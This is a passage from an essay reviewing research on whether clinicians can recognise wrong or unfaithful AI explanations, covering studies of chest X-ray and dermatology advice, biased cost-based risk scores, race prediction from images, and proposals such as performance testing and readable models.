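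The participants worked in general hospital medicine and were younger than average for the profession. Radiologists might have recognised the fault more often, and any clinician might take more care with a real patient than in an online survey. Still, the regulators hope that ordinary hospital clinicians, as well as radiologists, can catch a model's faults by reviewing its reasoning.

Doctors do sometimes react strongly to an implausible explanation. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) studied clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics who could click through to the evidence behind a prediction. When the system gave weight to something illogical, such as a risk factor with a value of zero, they immediately lost trust in it. Being able to explore the evidence may explain why they noticed more than the clinicians in Jabbour's survey, but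 the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

The same clinicians dismissed unfamiliar reasons as artefacts of the software unless standard medical logic or outside evidence supported them. This habit would protect patients from a model that relied on nonsense, but it could also lead clinicians to reject a real sign of disease.

### Accurate statements in support of wrong advice

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) mainly tested wrong advice that came with convincing explanations. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant assessed 80 X-rays on which an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia or fluid in the lungs. Of these, 20 had no explanation, 20 had a Grad-CAM map, 20 had a written explanation and 20 had both. The AI was right 70% of the time.

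Three experienced radiologists had rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for the accuracy of what it conveyed about the film. Kayser and colleagues distinguish this from faithfulness, which they didn't test. An explanation can contain accurate statements and still accompany a wrong suggestion, for example by describing a real opacity and attributing it to the wrong disease. They named the four combinations:

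| | AI's suggestion wrong | AI's suggestion right |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation rated in the lower half** | revealing | confusing |
| **Explanation rated in the upper half** | misleading | convincing |

Across all the films, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy, but differences appeared when the researchers separated the AI's right suggestions from its wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, participants with only a written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with only a map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. When a wrong suggestion came with a highly rated written explanation, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation.

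Written explanations also increased agreement with the AI when the explanation was poor but the AI was right. In those cases accuracy was 6.6 points higher than with maps, because participants accepted the AI's suggestion despite the faults in its explanation. Overall, they agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they had only a written explanation, and 63.8% on average with the alternatives.

These results are a problem for the view that an explanation only needs to be a justification that people can check. A doctor who confirmed each statement in a highly rated explanation might become more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

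Kayser and colleagues also found that explanations sometimes helped. When good explanations accompanied right suggestions and poor ones accompanied wrong suggestions, participants given both text and a map were 6.3 points more accurate than those given no explanation. When the pairing was reversed, a map alone reduced accuracy by 4.9 points. So these practitioners responded to the quality of explanations, and a visibly poor one could help them reject a wrong suggestion.

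That is more encouraging than the result of Jabbour's survey. One reason may be that Kayser and colleagues asked participants, for every film, how useful the explanation had been in judging the AI, partly to make them engage with it. They also doubled the pay of those who scored in the top 20%. A hospital would need another way to get busy staff to consider explanations as carefully.

The participants' preferences were a poor guide to which explanations protected them from the model's mistakes. On average, they ranked written explanations first and maps last, below no explanation at all. They also thought the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the model with written explanations, although the same classifier produced the suggestions for both. A hospital that chose explanations by asking doctors which they liked would have picked written ones, which did most to make participants agree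 with mistakes.

### Experienced physicians and lay people

A larger study of skin disease had a more favourable result for doctors. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared 623 lay people with 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the final version under another title on 4 August 2026.

Participants each assessed 12 photographs, with and without AI. The lay people judged whether a mole was a melanoma or harmless. The physicians had the harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses without a list of options. The AI was right on ten of the 12 photographs for lay people and on nine or ten for physicians. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence level, while others also saw a Grad-CAM map, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can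 process images.

Lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with AI. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, with each type of explanation.

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

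Written explanations performed best overall only because the AI was usually right. If the gains and losses stayed the same but the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%, lay people would do better with the prediction alone. The explanations rarely contained invented signs of disease. More often, they applied standard melanoma criteria, such as asymmetry or an irregular border, to moles where those features were only partly present or hard to see.

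Wrong AI predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise. However, without AI the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong predictions could not have lowered their accuracy much. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without changing her score.

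The researchers also gave the same task to 320 medical students. They called a participant "deferential" if that person was never right on a photograph that the AI got wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0).

This definition counts lack of skill as deference. Suppose a physician has an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each photograph correctly, and the AI is wrong on two of them. Even if she never looked at the AI's advice, she would get both wrong about 78% of the time and count as deferential. Physicians may have looked less deferential than students partly because they were better at diagnosing skin disease. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people had been less accurate before seeing the AI's advice, since less accurate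 people are more likely to meet the definition.

The study is therefore good evidence that written explanations make lay people follow an AI, whether it is right or wrong. It is weaker evidence that physicians resist wrong advice, though experience plausibly helps. Feeling knowledgeable may not be enough to resist it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested people without specialist training. With one type of explanation, those who said they knew the answer immediately still accepted 28.6% of the AI's wrong answers.

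DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that physicians' accuracy rose 25.8 points with the AI's prediction alone and 17.7 points when a written explanation came with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Written explanations did improve the match between physicians' confidence and their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This is useful because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can ask for a second opinion.

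### Why rejecting wrong advice is a different skill

Xu and colleagues' written explanations also show why resisting wrong advice isn't the same as detecting an unfaithful explanation. An image classifier made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V then wrote a justification based on the classifier's output. Even when the diagnosis was right, nothing ensured that the justification matched how the classifier had reached it. The researchers measured whether people reached the right diagnosis, not whether they realised that the justification might not match the classifier's process.

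A physician who judges every diagnosis correctly can still approve most unfaithful explanations. Suppose she reviews 100 cases in which the AI is right 80 times, and half the explanations are unfaithful, for right and wrong answers alike. If she approves the explanation whenever the answer is right and rejects it whenever the answer is wrong, she will approve 40 of the 50 unfaithful explanations, a false-approval rate of 80%. She will also approve 40 of the 50 faithful ones, so her approval carries no information about faithfulness.

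In practice, faithfulness and accuracy may be related, so that her approvals would carry some information.

Checking AI advice against their own knowledge protects doctors from wrong advice, but it may also make them accept unfaithful explanations. In Zewe's MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the study's lead author, Orson Xu, suggests that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, whereas a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. The clinician's check works well when the explanation contradicts what she knows, but an unfaithful explanation can agree with everything she knows and so win her approval. Han and colleagues' doctors did this when they gave credit to sensible maps with very low scores.

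Doctors with more expertise could therefore accept fewer wrong diagnoses but approve more unfaithful explanations. Nobody has tested both effects in the same group of specialists. To do so, researchers would need to use a real model, vary whether its answer is correct separately from whether its explanation is faithful, and ask the specialists about each.

### Why people accept bad explanations

Researchers usually offer psychological reasons for these results, but their experiments support some of the reasons better than others.

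Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people either to make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion or to see the suggestion first. Seeing it first increased the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, although this wasn't statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, among those given written explanations. Random assignment makes it less likely that a difference in skill explains the result. But the 153 physicians were split among eight combinations of explanation and order, about 19 in each, so an increase of 19 points is about four people. Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

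In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article by his department, Columbia DBMI, Xu attributes the effect to automation bias. The preprint also suggests *anchoring*, in which a first suggestion pulls later judgements towards it. The experiment measured the effect of order but didn't show which of these processes caused it.

*Fluency*, the ease with which people can read and follow something, is another common explanation. Practitioners in Kayser and colleagues' study and lay people in Xu and colleagues' study both followed wrong advice more often when it came with text than with a heat map. The difference was measured, but fluency as its cause is conjecture. Text also contains more detail than a heat map and can sound more confident. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would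 have to give people the same reasons in smooth and awkward prose.

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Han and colleagues think something like this may lead specialists to focus on whether a map fits their knowledge. Their results are consistent with it, since the doctors had classified each film before they saw the map. But the doctors might instead have misunderstood the faithfulness score, or distrusted a number they had only just learned about. Misunderstanding is less likely, because the students who had learned about butterflies studied computer science and behaved in much the same way. A direct test would change a doctor's initial belief, for instance by giving her a different patient history, and see whether her opinion of the same map changed.

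The effect of time pressure has the least evidence, though it is a concern on busy wards. None of these experiments randomly gave some doctors less time than others. Kayser and colleagues found that participants took 36.0 seconds per film with no explanation, 39.6 with a map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. The explanation's accuracy didn't significantly affect the time, so participants apparently didn't slow down when an explanation was poor. A deadline might make them either rely on the AI more or skip the explanation and read the film themselves.

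## Whether professional knowledge and past records are the right standard

A reviewer with unlimited time and attention could find every place where an explanation departs from a guideline or case record. She still couldn't be sure whether the explanation was good, because guidelines and records have faults. A bad explanation can match them, and a departure may be a mistake or may reflect something the profession hasn't noticed yet.

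### Matches that come from memory

Language models' training text probably includes many of the guidelines and case reports that reviewers would use to check the models' explanations. A model can therefore write out a guideline's reasoning from memory without using it to reach the answer. Suppose a model recommends admitting a pneumonia patient to hospital because her notes resemble those of many admitted patients. Explanations of such decisions usually mention breathing rate, blood pressure and age, so the model's explanation does too. It would match the guideline even if none of the three had affected the recommendation.

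A tester can check whether a model uses a guideline's text or relies on memory by altering the guideline. Suppose the real one recommends admission for anyone who takes 30 or more breaths a minute. The tester can give the model a made-up version with a limit of 40, tell it to follow that version, and ask about a patient who takes 35. The model should change its advice if it uses the text, but if it relies on memory, it may keep the old limit, or quote the new limit and still give the old advice.

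Bergamaschi and colleagues' test with superseded guidelines suggests that models don't rely only on memory. But the Llama model kept discussing acute mountain sickness when the question was about the chronic form, as a model relying on memory might.

Published cases have the same problem, because companies can train models on the open-access reports that benchmarks such as MedCaseReasoning use. A model trained on a report may repeat the report's reasons and get a high score for reasoning recall without working through the case. Using only recent reports, as Qiu and colleagues did, helps only with models whose training data end before those reports were published. A tester could instead change a decisive finding in a published case, such as a biopsy result, so that the original diagnosis is no longer right. If the model still gives that diagnosis for the published reasons, it has probably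 memorized the report.

A match is more informative when the system could not have copied it. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside AlphaZero's network, even though the program never saw a human game. This rules out imitation of human players, but it doesn't prove that AlphaZero used each concept to choose its moves.

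### Records of the wrong thing

Past cases can mislead reviewers if the records measure something other than what the reviewers care about. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million people a year. The program was supposed to find patients with complex health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

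Accurate predictions of cost underestimated Black patients' need for care. Cost seems a reasonable stand-in for need because sicker people cost more on average, but Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination may all have reduced the care that Black patients received. At the risk score where the hospital selected patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

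If a hospital had compared the program's predictions with its spending records, it would have found nothing wrong:

| Risk score | Black patients' costs the following year | White patients' costs the following year |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Top 5% | $35,541 | $34,059 |

The study didn't examine explanations, but they would have passed the same check. Suppose the explanation for a low score was that a patient had spent little on care the year before. The records would have shown that such patients usually cost little the next year as well. The explanation could also have been faithful, since the program did use past costs. It would still have been a bad reason to deny help to a sick patient who had trouble getting care.

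Judged by spending records, a more biased model would even have looked better than a less biased one. Obermeyer and colleagues trained several models, including one to predict total cost and one to predict chronic conditions. The top 3% of patients chosen by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for those chosen by the chronic conditions model. But only 14.1% of the patients chosen by the cost model were Black, compared with 26.7% for the other model.

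The industry's usual test, how well a program predicts cost, would not have exposed the problem either. The Society of Actuaries had used it to evaluate the ten most widely used programs, including this one. Doctors did little to correct the bias, although the hospital gave them information about patients with above-average scores and asked them to consider enrolling them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the doctors were not responsible for the whole difference.

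Other parts of the patients' records, including diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory results, did expose the bias. Past records can therefore be a good check if someone first decides which of them measure what matters. Even a count of diagnoses is imperfect, because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions.

Records can also repeat a mistake. Linzmayer and Elhadad note that doctors sometimes copy an early diagnostic error from one progress note to the next until it reads as confirmed history. An explanation that cites the error will agree with the later notes that repeat it, but those notes are not independent evidence. Such errors can also mislead models. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiment, adding a false clinical claim to each question lowered a small open model's accuracy from 47% to 20%.

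### Loans the bank never made

Past decisions can also leave gaps in the records. A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose 200 people with short credit histories applied for loans, and the bank lent only to the 40 with the most savings, two of whom defaulted. An AI system now describes a new applicant as a bad risk because of her short credit history, and a reviewer wants to check this reason against past cases.

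In the records, 5% of borrowers with short histories defaulted. If other borrowers default at the same rate, the AI's reason looks wrong. But these 40 borrowers had unusually large savings, so they are a poor guide to the 160 people the bank refused. The default rate for all 200 would have been 1% if none of those 160 had defaulted, and 81% if all of them had. More records of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range, because they would also lack repayment outcomes for the people the bank refused. To narrow it, the bank would have to lend to some people it would normally refuse, or find out how the people it refused repaid other lenders.

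The reviewer could compare the explanation with the bank's past decisions instead of its outcomes. Loan officers refused 80% of applicants with short histories, so the AI's reason matches their practice. That match doesn't show the reason is sound, because the officers may have been turning away good customers for years.

The outcomes analysis that US regulators recommend to banks has the same gap if it covers only loans the bank made. Hospitals can have this problem too, because doctors seldom order a biopsy when a scan looks normal, so the hospital may never learn that the patient had an early tumour. In the asthma case, the outcomes were known, but intensive care had changed them.

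### When the guideline changes

Guidelines can draw on clinical trials and research from many hospitals, but they go out of date. In 2005 the American Thoracic Society and the Infectious Diseases Society of America published guidance on "healthcare-associated pneumonia", a category that included pneumonia in people who lived in nursing homes or had recently been in hospital. The guidance generally recommended broad-spectrum antibiotics for these patients in case they had drug-resistant bacteria. In 2019 the same societies recommended abandoning the category. Studies had found that it poorly predicted resistant bacteria in most settings and had increased the use of these antibiotics without any apparent benefit to patients.

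Suppose an AI system recommends broad-spectrum antibiotics for a patient with pneumonia and explains that it did so because she lives in a nursing home. That explanation would have agreed with the guidance in 2010, but by 2020 it would have contradicted the guidance unless local evidence supported the recommendation. The explanation would have been equally faithful in both years, because neither it nor the model had changed.

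Guidelines also differ between places, as Bergamaschi and colleagues found when they compared the US and international editions of one reference work. Specialists' advice can vary in the same way. Hundreds of hospitals around the world used IBM's Watson system for cancer treatment before IBM discontinued it in 2022. In *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, Hekler and Buettner (2026) attribute its problems in use to synthetic training data, bias towards a single institution and a poor fit with local practice. Doctors at that institution might have approved an explanation that doctors elsewhere would have rejected.

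Guidelines are also harder to apply to patients with several conditions, because most guidelines deal with one disease at a time and the trials behind them often exclude people with other serious illnesses. Arthritis guidelines commonly recommend anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen for a painful knee, while heart failure guidelines advise against them. For a patient with both conditions, an explanation that warns against ibuprofen because of her heart failure is sound, but a reviewer who worked only from the list of recommended arthritis treatments might count the missing drug as an omission.

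### Unfamiliar reasons in a Zurich intensive care unit

When an explanation doesn't match existing knowledge, people may disagree about what to do next. In *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals*, Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023) followed clinicians and developers for about a year as they designed a tool for a neurological intensive care unit in Zurich. The tool predicted delayed cerebral ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the brain that can follow a haemorrhage. It also showed how much each test result contributed to the patient's risk score.

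Bienefeld and colleagues found three differences between the two groups:

| | Developers | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| What an explanation is for | understanding what the model does | checking that its result makes clinical sense |
| Most trusted source | the data | the patient |
| Attitude to new patterns | a chance to learn something | a reason for doubt until research supports them |

The developers had added the contribution scores to make the model easier to understand. But one senior doctor described themselves as "not a mathematician" and wanted to know what had happened to the patient on the day the risk rose. Another pointed out that the tool "cannot see, hear, or touch the patient", so it would miss an arm that had stopped moving.

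Only four of the study's 112 participants were developers, and 95 took part in a survey of doctors and nurses. The comparison between developers and clinicians therefore relies mainly on 11 interviews and a six-person focus group at one hospital. It usefully describes how people can misunderstand each other, but it is weak evidence for claims about clinicians or developers in general.

One doctor found the tool hard to trust because it repeatedly gave weight to creatinine, a substance that doctors measure to check kidney function, and the doctor knew of no research linking it to this complication. "But what if the machine was indeed correct?" the doctor asked, since it might then have found a new warning sign.

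The link between creatinine and the complication could well be due to chance. The model's developers had data on only 143 patients and considered 60 factors. Even if none of those factors were connected with the complication, about three would be expected to appear connected at the usual 5% significance level. Clinicians could test this by checking whether creatinine also predicts the complication in new patients, preferably at other hospitals. Even if it did, lowering a patient's creatinine might not protect her. Bienefeld and colleagues warn that the model learned only correlations, so a lower risk score after such a change would not mean that the real risk had fallen.

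### Race in medical images

Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from a scan. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that neural networks can predict it well. The researchers used patients' self-reported race, and defined race as a social category, not a biological one. On chest X-rays from datasets not used in training, the networks' AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99 (chance is 0.5).

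Specialists could not have judged an explanation of these predictions, because they did not know which part of the film it should highlight. Saliency maps didn't help, since no region was consistently important. When the researchers covered the areas the maps highlighted, the AUROC fell but was still at least 0.67.

Gichoya and colleagues then tested whether the networks could be relying on something familiar. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A combination of age, sex, disease and body size reached 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the films, which include bone, made little difference to the networks' performance. The networks still predicted race well from films that the researchers had filtered so heavily that radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays.

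A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75, so differences in disease may have contributed more than the other tests suggest. The results on outside datasets showed that the films contain information about race, whatever radiologists believed, but Gichoya and colleagues never found out which features the networks used.

A similar test on ultrasound videos of the heart gave a different result. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a model's predictions of age and sex held up at another institution, but its predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The experiments suggested that the model was picking up other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the data. A cardiologist who dismissed these predictions of race as an artefact would have been largely right, unlike a radiologist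 who dismissed those made from X-rays.

Measurements that look ordinary can also contain information about race. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. A doctor would have no reason to object to an explanation that cited heart rate and blood pressure, even if the model had used them partly as a substitute for race.

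### Pain that the standard grade missed

An unfamiliar signal in an X-ray can also be medically useful. Radiologists usually grade knee arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something inside it that the grade misses.

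To test this, researchers trained a neural network on knee X-rays from 2,877 patients to predict the pain patients reported instead of the grade radiologists gave. They then tried it on 1,295 other patients and measured how much of the difference in pain its score could account for.

| Adjusted for | Gap in pain score between Black and other patients | Share of the gap accounted for |
|---|---|---|
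| Nothing | 10.6 points | |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's score | 6.1 points | 43% |

If the researchers had used the radiologists' grade as the correct answer, they would have counted the network as wrong in exactly the cases where it had found something the grade missed. They could tell it had found something because they had the patients' own reports of pain.

Networks can recognise race from X-rays, but this one had learned more than that. The researchers found that its score predicted pain even among patients of the same race, and did so better than the radiologists' grade. The network could still have predicted more pain for Black patients partly because it recognised their race, which could account for part of the 43%.

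The researchers don't know which features of the knee the network used, and the score needs testing on an independent population. The score explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. If surgeons used the score instead of the grade to help decide who is eligible for a knee replacement, 22% of Black patients' knees would qualify, up from 11%. The study could not show whether those patients would benefit from surgery.

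### Chess ideas that grandmasters missed

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach experts knowledge from a machine that was new to them. They first paired the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with worse lines it had considered. For each pair, they looked for a vector *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, whose dot product with the network's internal activity, *v*·*z*, was higher along the chosen line than along the worse one. They treated each such vector as a possible chess concept.

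To find concepts worth teaching, the researchers first tested whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each candidate from examples, and removed the 97.6% that failed. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because those concepts were not clearly more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

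| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opposing king, then moved the bishop back to the grandmaster's square. The weakness made it possible to sacrifice the queen later for a long-term advantage. Without it, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

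Together, the grandmasters went from solving 25% of the puzzles to solving 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts and got worse on two. But Schut and colleagues counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with the program. The reason to believe its moves are good is that it plays better than any human. The study had no comparison group, so the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, and it doesn't establish that AlphaZero chose its moves because of the concepts they had extracted.

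Unfamiliar ideas are unusually easy to test in chess, because a program can play out the same position thousands of times and count the wins. A doctor who wonders whether creatinine is a real warning sign can't replay a patient's illness, and may have to wait months to collect enough cases.

### What an imperfect standard can still catch

Defenders of specialist review can accept that professional knowledge is incomplete, because their case requires only that serious errors often conflict with it, as the asthma rule did. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 explanations, 50 of which contain a serious error. If reviewers flag 40 of these and 10% of the other 950, the hospital has 135 explanations to investigate instead of 1,000. About 30% of the flagged explanations contain a serious error, compared with 5% of the original set, and the 95 false alarms might include a discovery.

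This use of review also fits what clinicians ask for. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interviews and similar research, found that people considered explanations particularly important when an AI system's result differed from the clinician's judgement. Developers may also benefit. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, feedback from experienced gastroenterologists indicated that the explanations were not fully ready for clinical use, but the researchers still thought they could give developers important insights into the model.

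The defence doesn't work for errors that the standard shares. If all 50 faulty explanations had treated low spending as a sign of good health, reviewers who compared them with spending records would have had no reason to flag any of them. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, recommend testing models with built-in expert knowledge in circumstances where that knowledge is incomplete or inappropriate. Hospitals could test specialist review the same way, for example by reporting separately how well it works for patients with several diseases.

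The defence also assumes that somebody will investigate the mismatches. Bienefeld and colleagues cite Henry and colleagues' study of an early warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Clinicians trusted the alerts only once patients had symptoms, so the system had to delay them until then. The delay removed the disagreement between the clinicians and the system, but the clinicians lost some of the early warning.

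## What can replace or strengthen specialist review

If a hospital can't count on specialists to recognise a bad explanation, it can judge the AI system by its results and ignore the explanations, or choose a model simple enough for specialists to read. It can also keep specialist review but redesign it so that reviewers are more likely to reject bad explanations.

### Judging the system by its results

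*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues for testing how well a clinical system performs instead of relying on explanations of its individual decisions. It calls for "rigorous internal and external validation", which means testing the system on new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data and on patients from other hospitals. According to the summary of this argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), a doctor often can't tell whether the explanation of a single prediction is sensible and falls back on intuition. Explanations may still be useful in aggregate. For example, a developer who looks through 1,000 heat maps might notice that 300 highlight the corner of the film.

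A performance test compares the system's answers with what patients turned out to have, so a persuasive explanation can't improve the score. The test also works for any kind of model. Doctors similarly prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, although nobody knows how. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) describes a related view, that clinicians care more about whether a system is accurate and validated than about how it reaches its answers. If a pneumonia model had been right on 95% of chest X-rays from ten hospitals that supplied none of its training data, that would be a better reason to rely on it than specialists' approval of its heat maps.

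But a test reveals only the failures that occur in the test data, and an average can hide even those. Suppose a model is right on 1,880 of 2,000 films, or 94%. Forty of the films come from patients who have had part of a lung removed, and the model gets 20 of those wrong. It is right on 94.9% of the other films, so a reader could hardly tell from the overall figure that it does no better than chance on these patients. The hospital would find out if it reported their results separately, but it has to think of doing so. If such patients are rarer, say one in 1,000, a random sample of 2,000 has a 14% chance of including none.

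Researchers call this problem *hidden stratification*. Oakden-Rayner, who co-wrote the argument for performance testing, also has a 2020 paper on the clinically meaningful failures that hidden stratification causes in medical imaging (Oakden-Rayner, 2022).

Testing a model at other hospitals may not reveal a shortcut that also works there. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, mentions a neural network that had picked up on the word "portable" on X-rays, which describes the type of machine. If most hospitals use portable machines for their sickest patients, a model that relies on the word could do well at all of them and still miss pneumonia in someone who walked in. Based on their COVID-19 networks, DeGrave and colleagues warn that "external test set validation alone may be insufficient" to detect badly behaved models, in a passage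 quoted in HealthExec's *Mute AI not to be trusted to help make imaging-based diagnoses*. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (2026) adds that a model might keep its accuracy in a new setting while relying on different features.

Cinà and colleagues reply to Ghassemi and colleagues that hospitals can test a system thoroughly and still ask for explanations. Trials are slow and expensive, and their patients often differ from those in ordinary practice. If an explanation shows that a model is clinically implausible, developers can drop the model before paying for a trial. Cinà and colleagues also think that explanations of single predictions are more useful for patient records than for images, because a doctor knows what a high glucose level means but can't interpret a single pixel. However, a doctor who understands the explanation still can't tell whether the model used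 the glucose level.

Explanations and tests of the model work best together. When a heat map highlights the word "portable" on an X-ray, a developer may suspect that the model relies on the type of machine, and can test it on sick patients whose X-rays came from fixed machines. The explanation doesn't have to be faithful to be useful here, because the test will show whether the suspicion was right.

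### Reading the model itself

Cynthia Rudin proposes using models that people can read instead of explaining complex models after the fact. She argues that a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, the reviewer doesn't know which 10% of cases to distrust.

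Even an explanation that matches all of a model's predictions can give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a model uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. In the data Rudin has studied, both are correlated with race, so the explanation "because this person is black" could match the model's predictions quite well even though the model never used race.

A readable model avoids this problem because reviewers see the calculation. Rudin's example is a complete model, learned from data from Broward County, Florida, that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

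- if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest;
- otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict arrest;
- otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict arrest;
- otherwise, predict no arrest.

On that data, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A judge who reads the list can see that it predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no record, and that it leaves out how serious the current charge is. COMPAS leaves this out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that.

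The program that found the list, CORELS, looks for the set of rules *f* that minimises

(share of training cases that *f* gets wrong) + *λ* × (number of rules in *f*).

With *λ* = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces errors by at least one percentage point. Searching every possible list would take far too long, so it uses mathematical results to rule out most of them.

Rudin thinks such a short list can compete with a complex model because many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well, and a large enough collection of good models probably includes a simple one. She presents this as a theory, but it fits her experience. When she worked to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Understanding the results and correcting the data improved the predictions much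 more.

Most of this evidence concerns tables of meaningful facts, such as age and number of offences. A chest X-ray is a grid of pixels, and a rule about the brightness of one pixel would be useless. For images, Rudin suggests networks that compare parts of a new image with *prototypes*, which are parts of training images the network has selected as typical. A network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training set. The network adds up the similarity scores to make its prediction, so they are part of the calculation. Rudin reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from.

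However, a deep network calculates the similarity. A radiologist can see that the network matched a patch of lung to a patch from an earlier pneumonia case, but not whether the match was based on the opacity or the contrast of the film. Rudin makes a similar complaint about saliency maps.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested a prototype-based model with nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar, who estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw its prototypes. The last improvement wasn't statistically significant, and some participants did worse with the prototypes than without them. The statistical test treated the stages as if different people had taken part in each, which makes a real improvement harder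 to detect. But even with the prototypes, participants were less accurate on average than the model alone, which had an average error of 9.4 days.

The other limit on readable models is size. Rudin notes that older methods can produce 200 conditions where five would be as accurate, and a doctor can't keep 200 conditions in mind. A language model has billions of parameters, and none of Rudin's examples comes close to answering a patient's question in prose. She also concedes that readable models take more computing and expertise to build, and that companies have little reason to sell a model that a customer could copy onto a card.

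One of her proposals would require anyone who introduces a black box model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. This would help even where a readable model isn't good enough, because a hospital could see how much accuracy it would gain by accepting a model that its specialists can't read.

### Testing explanations by their effect on decisions

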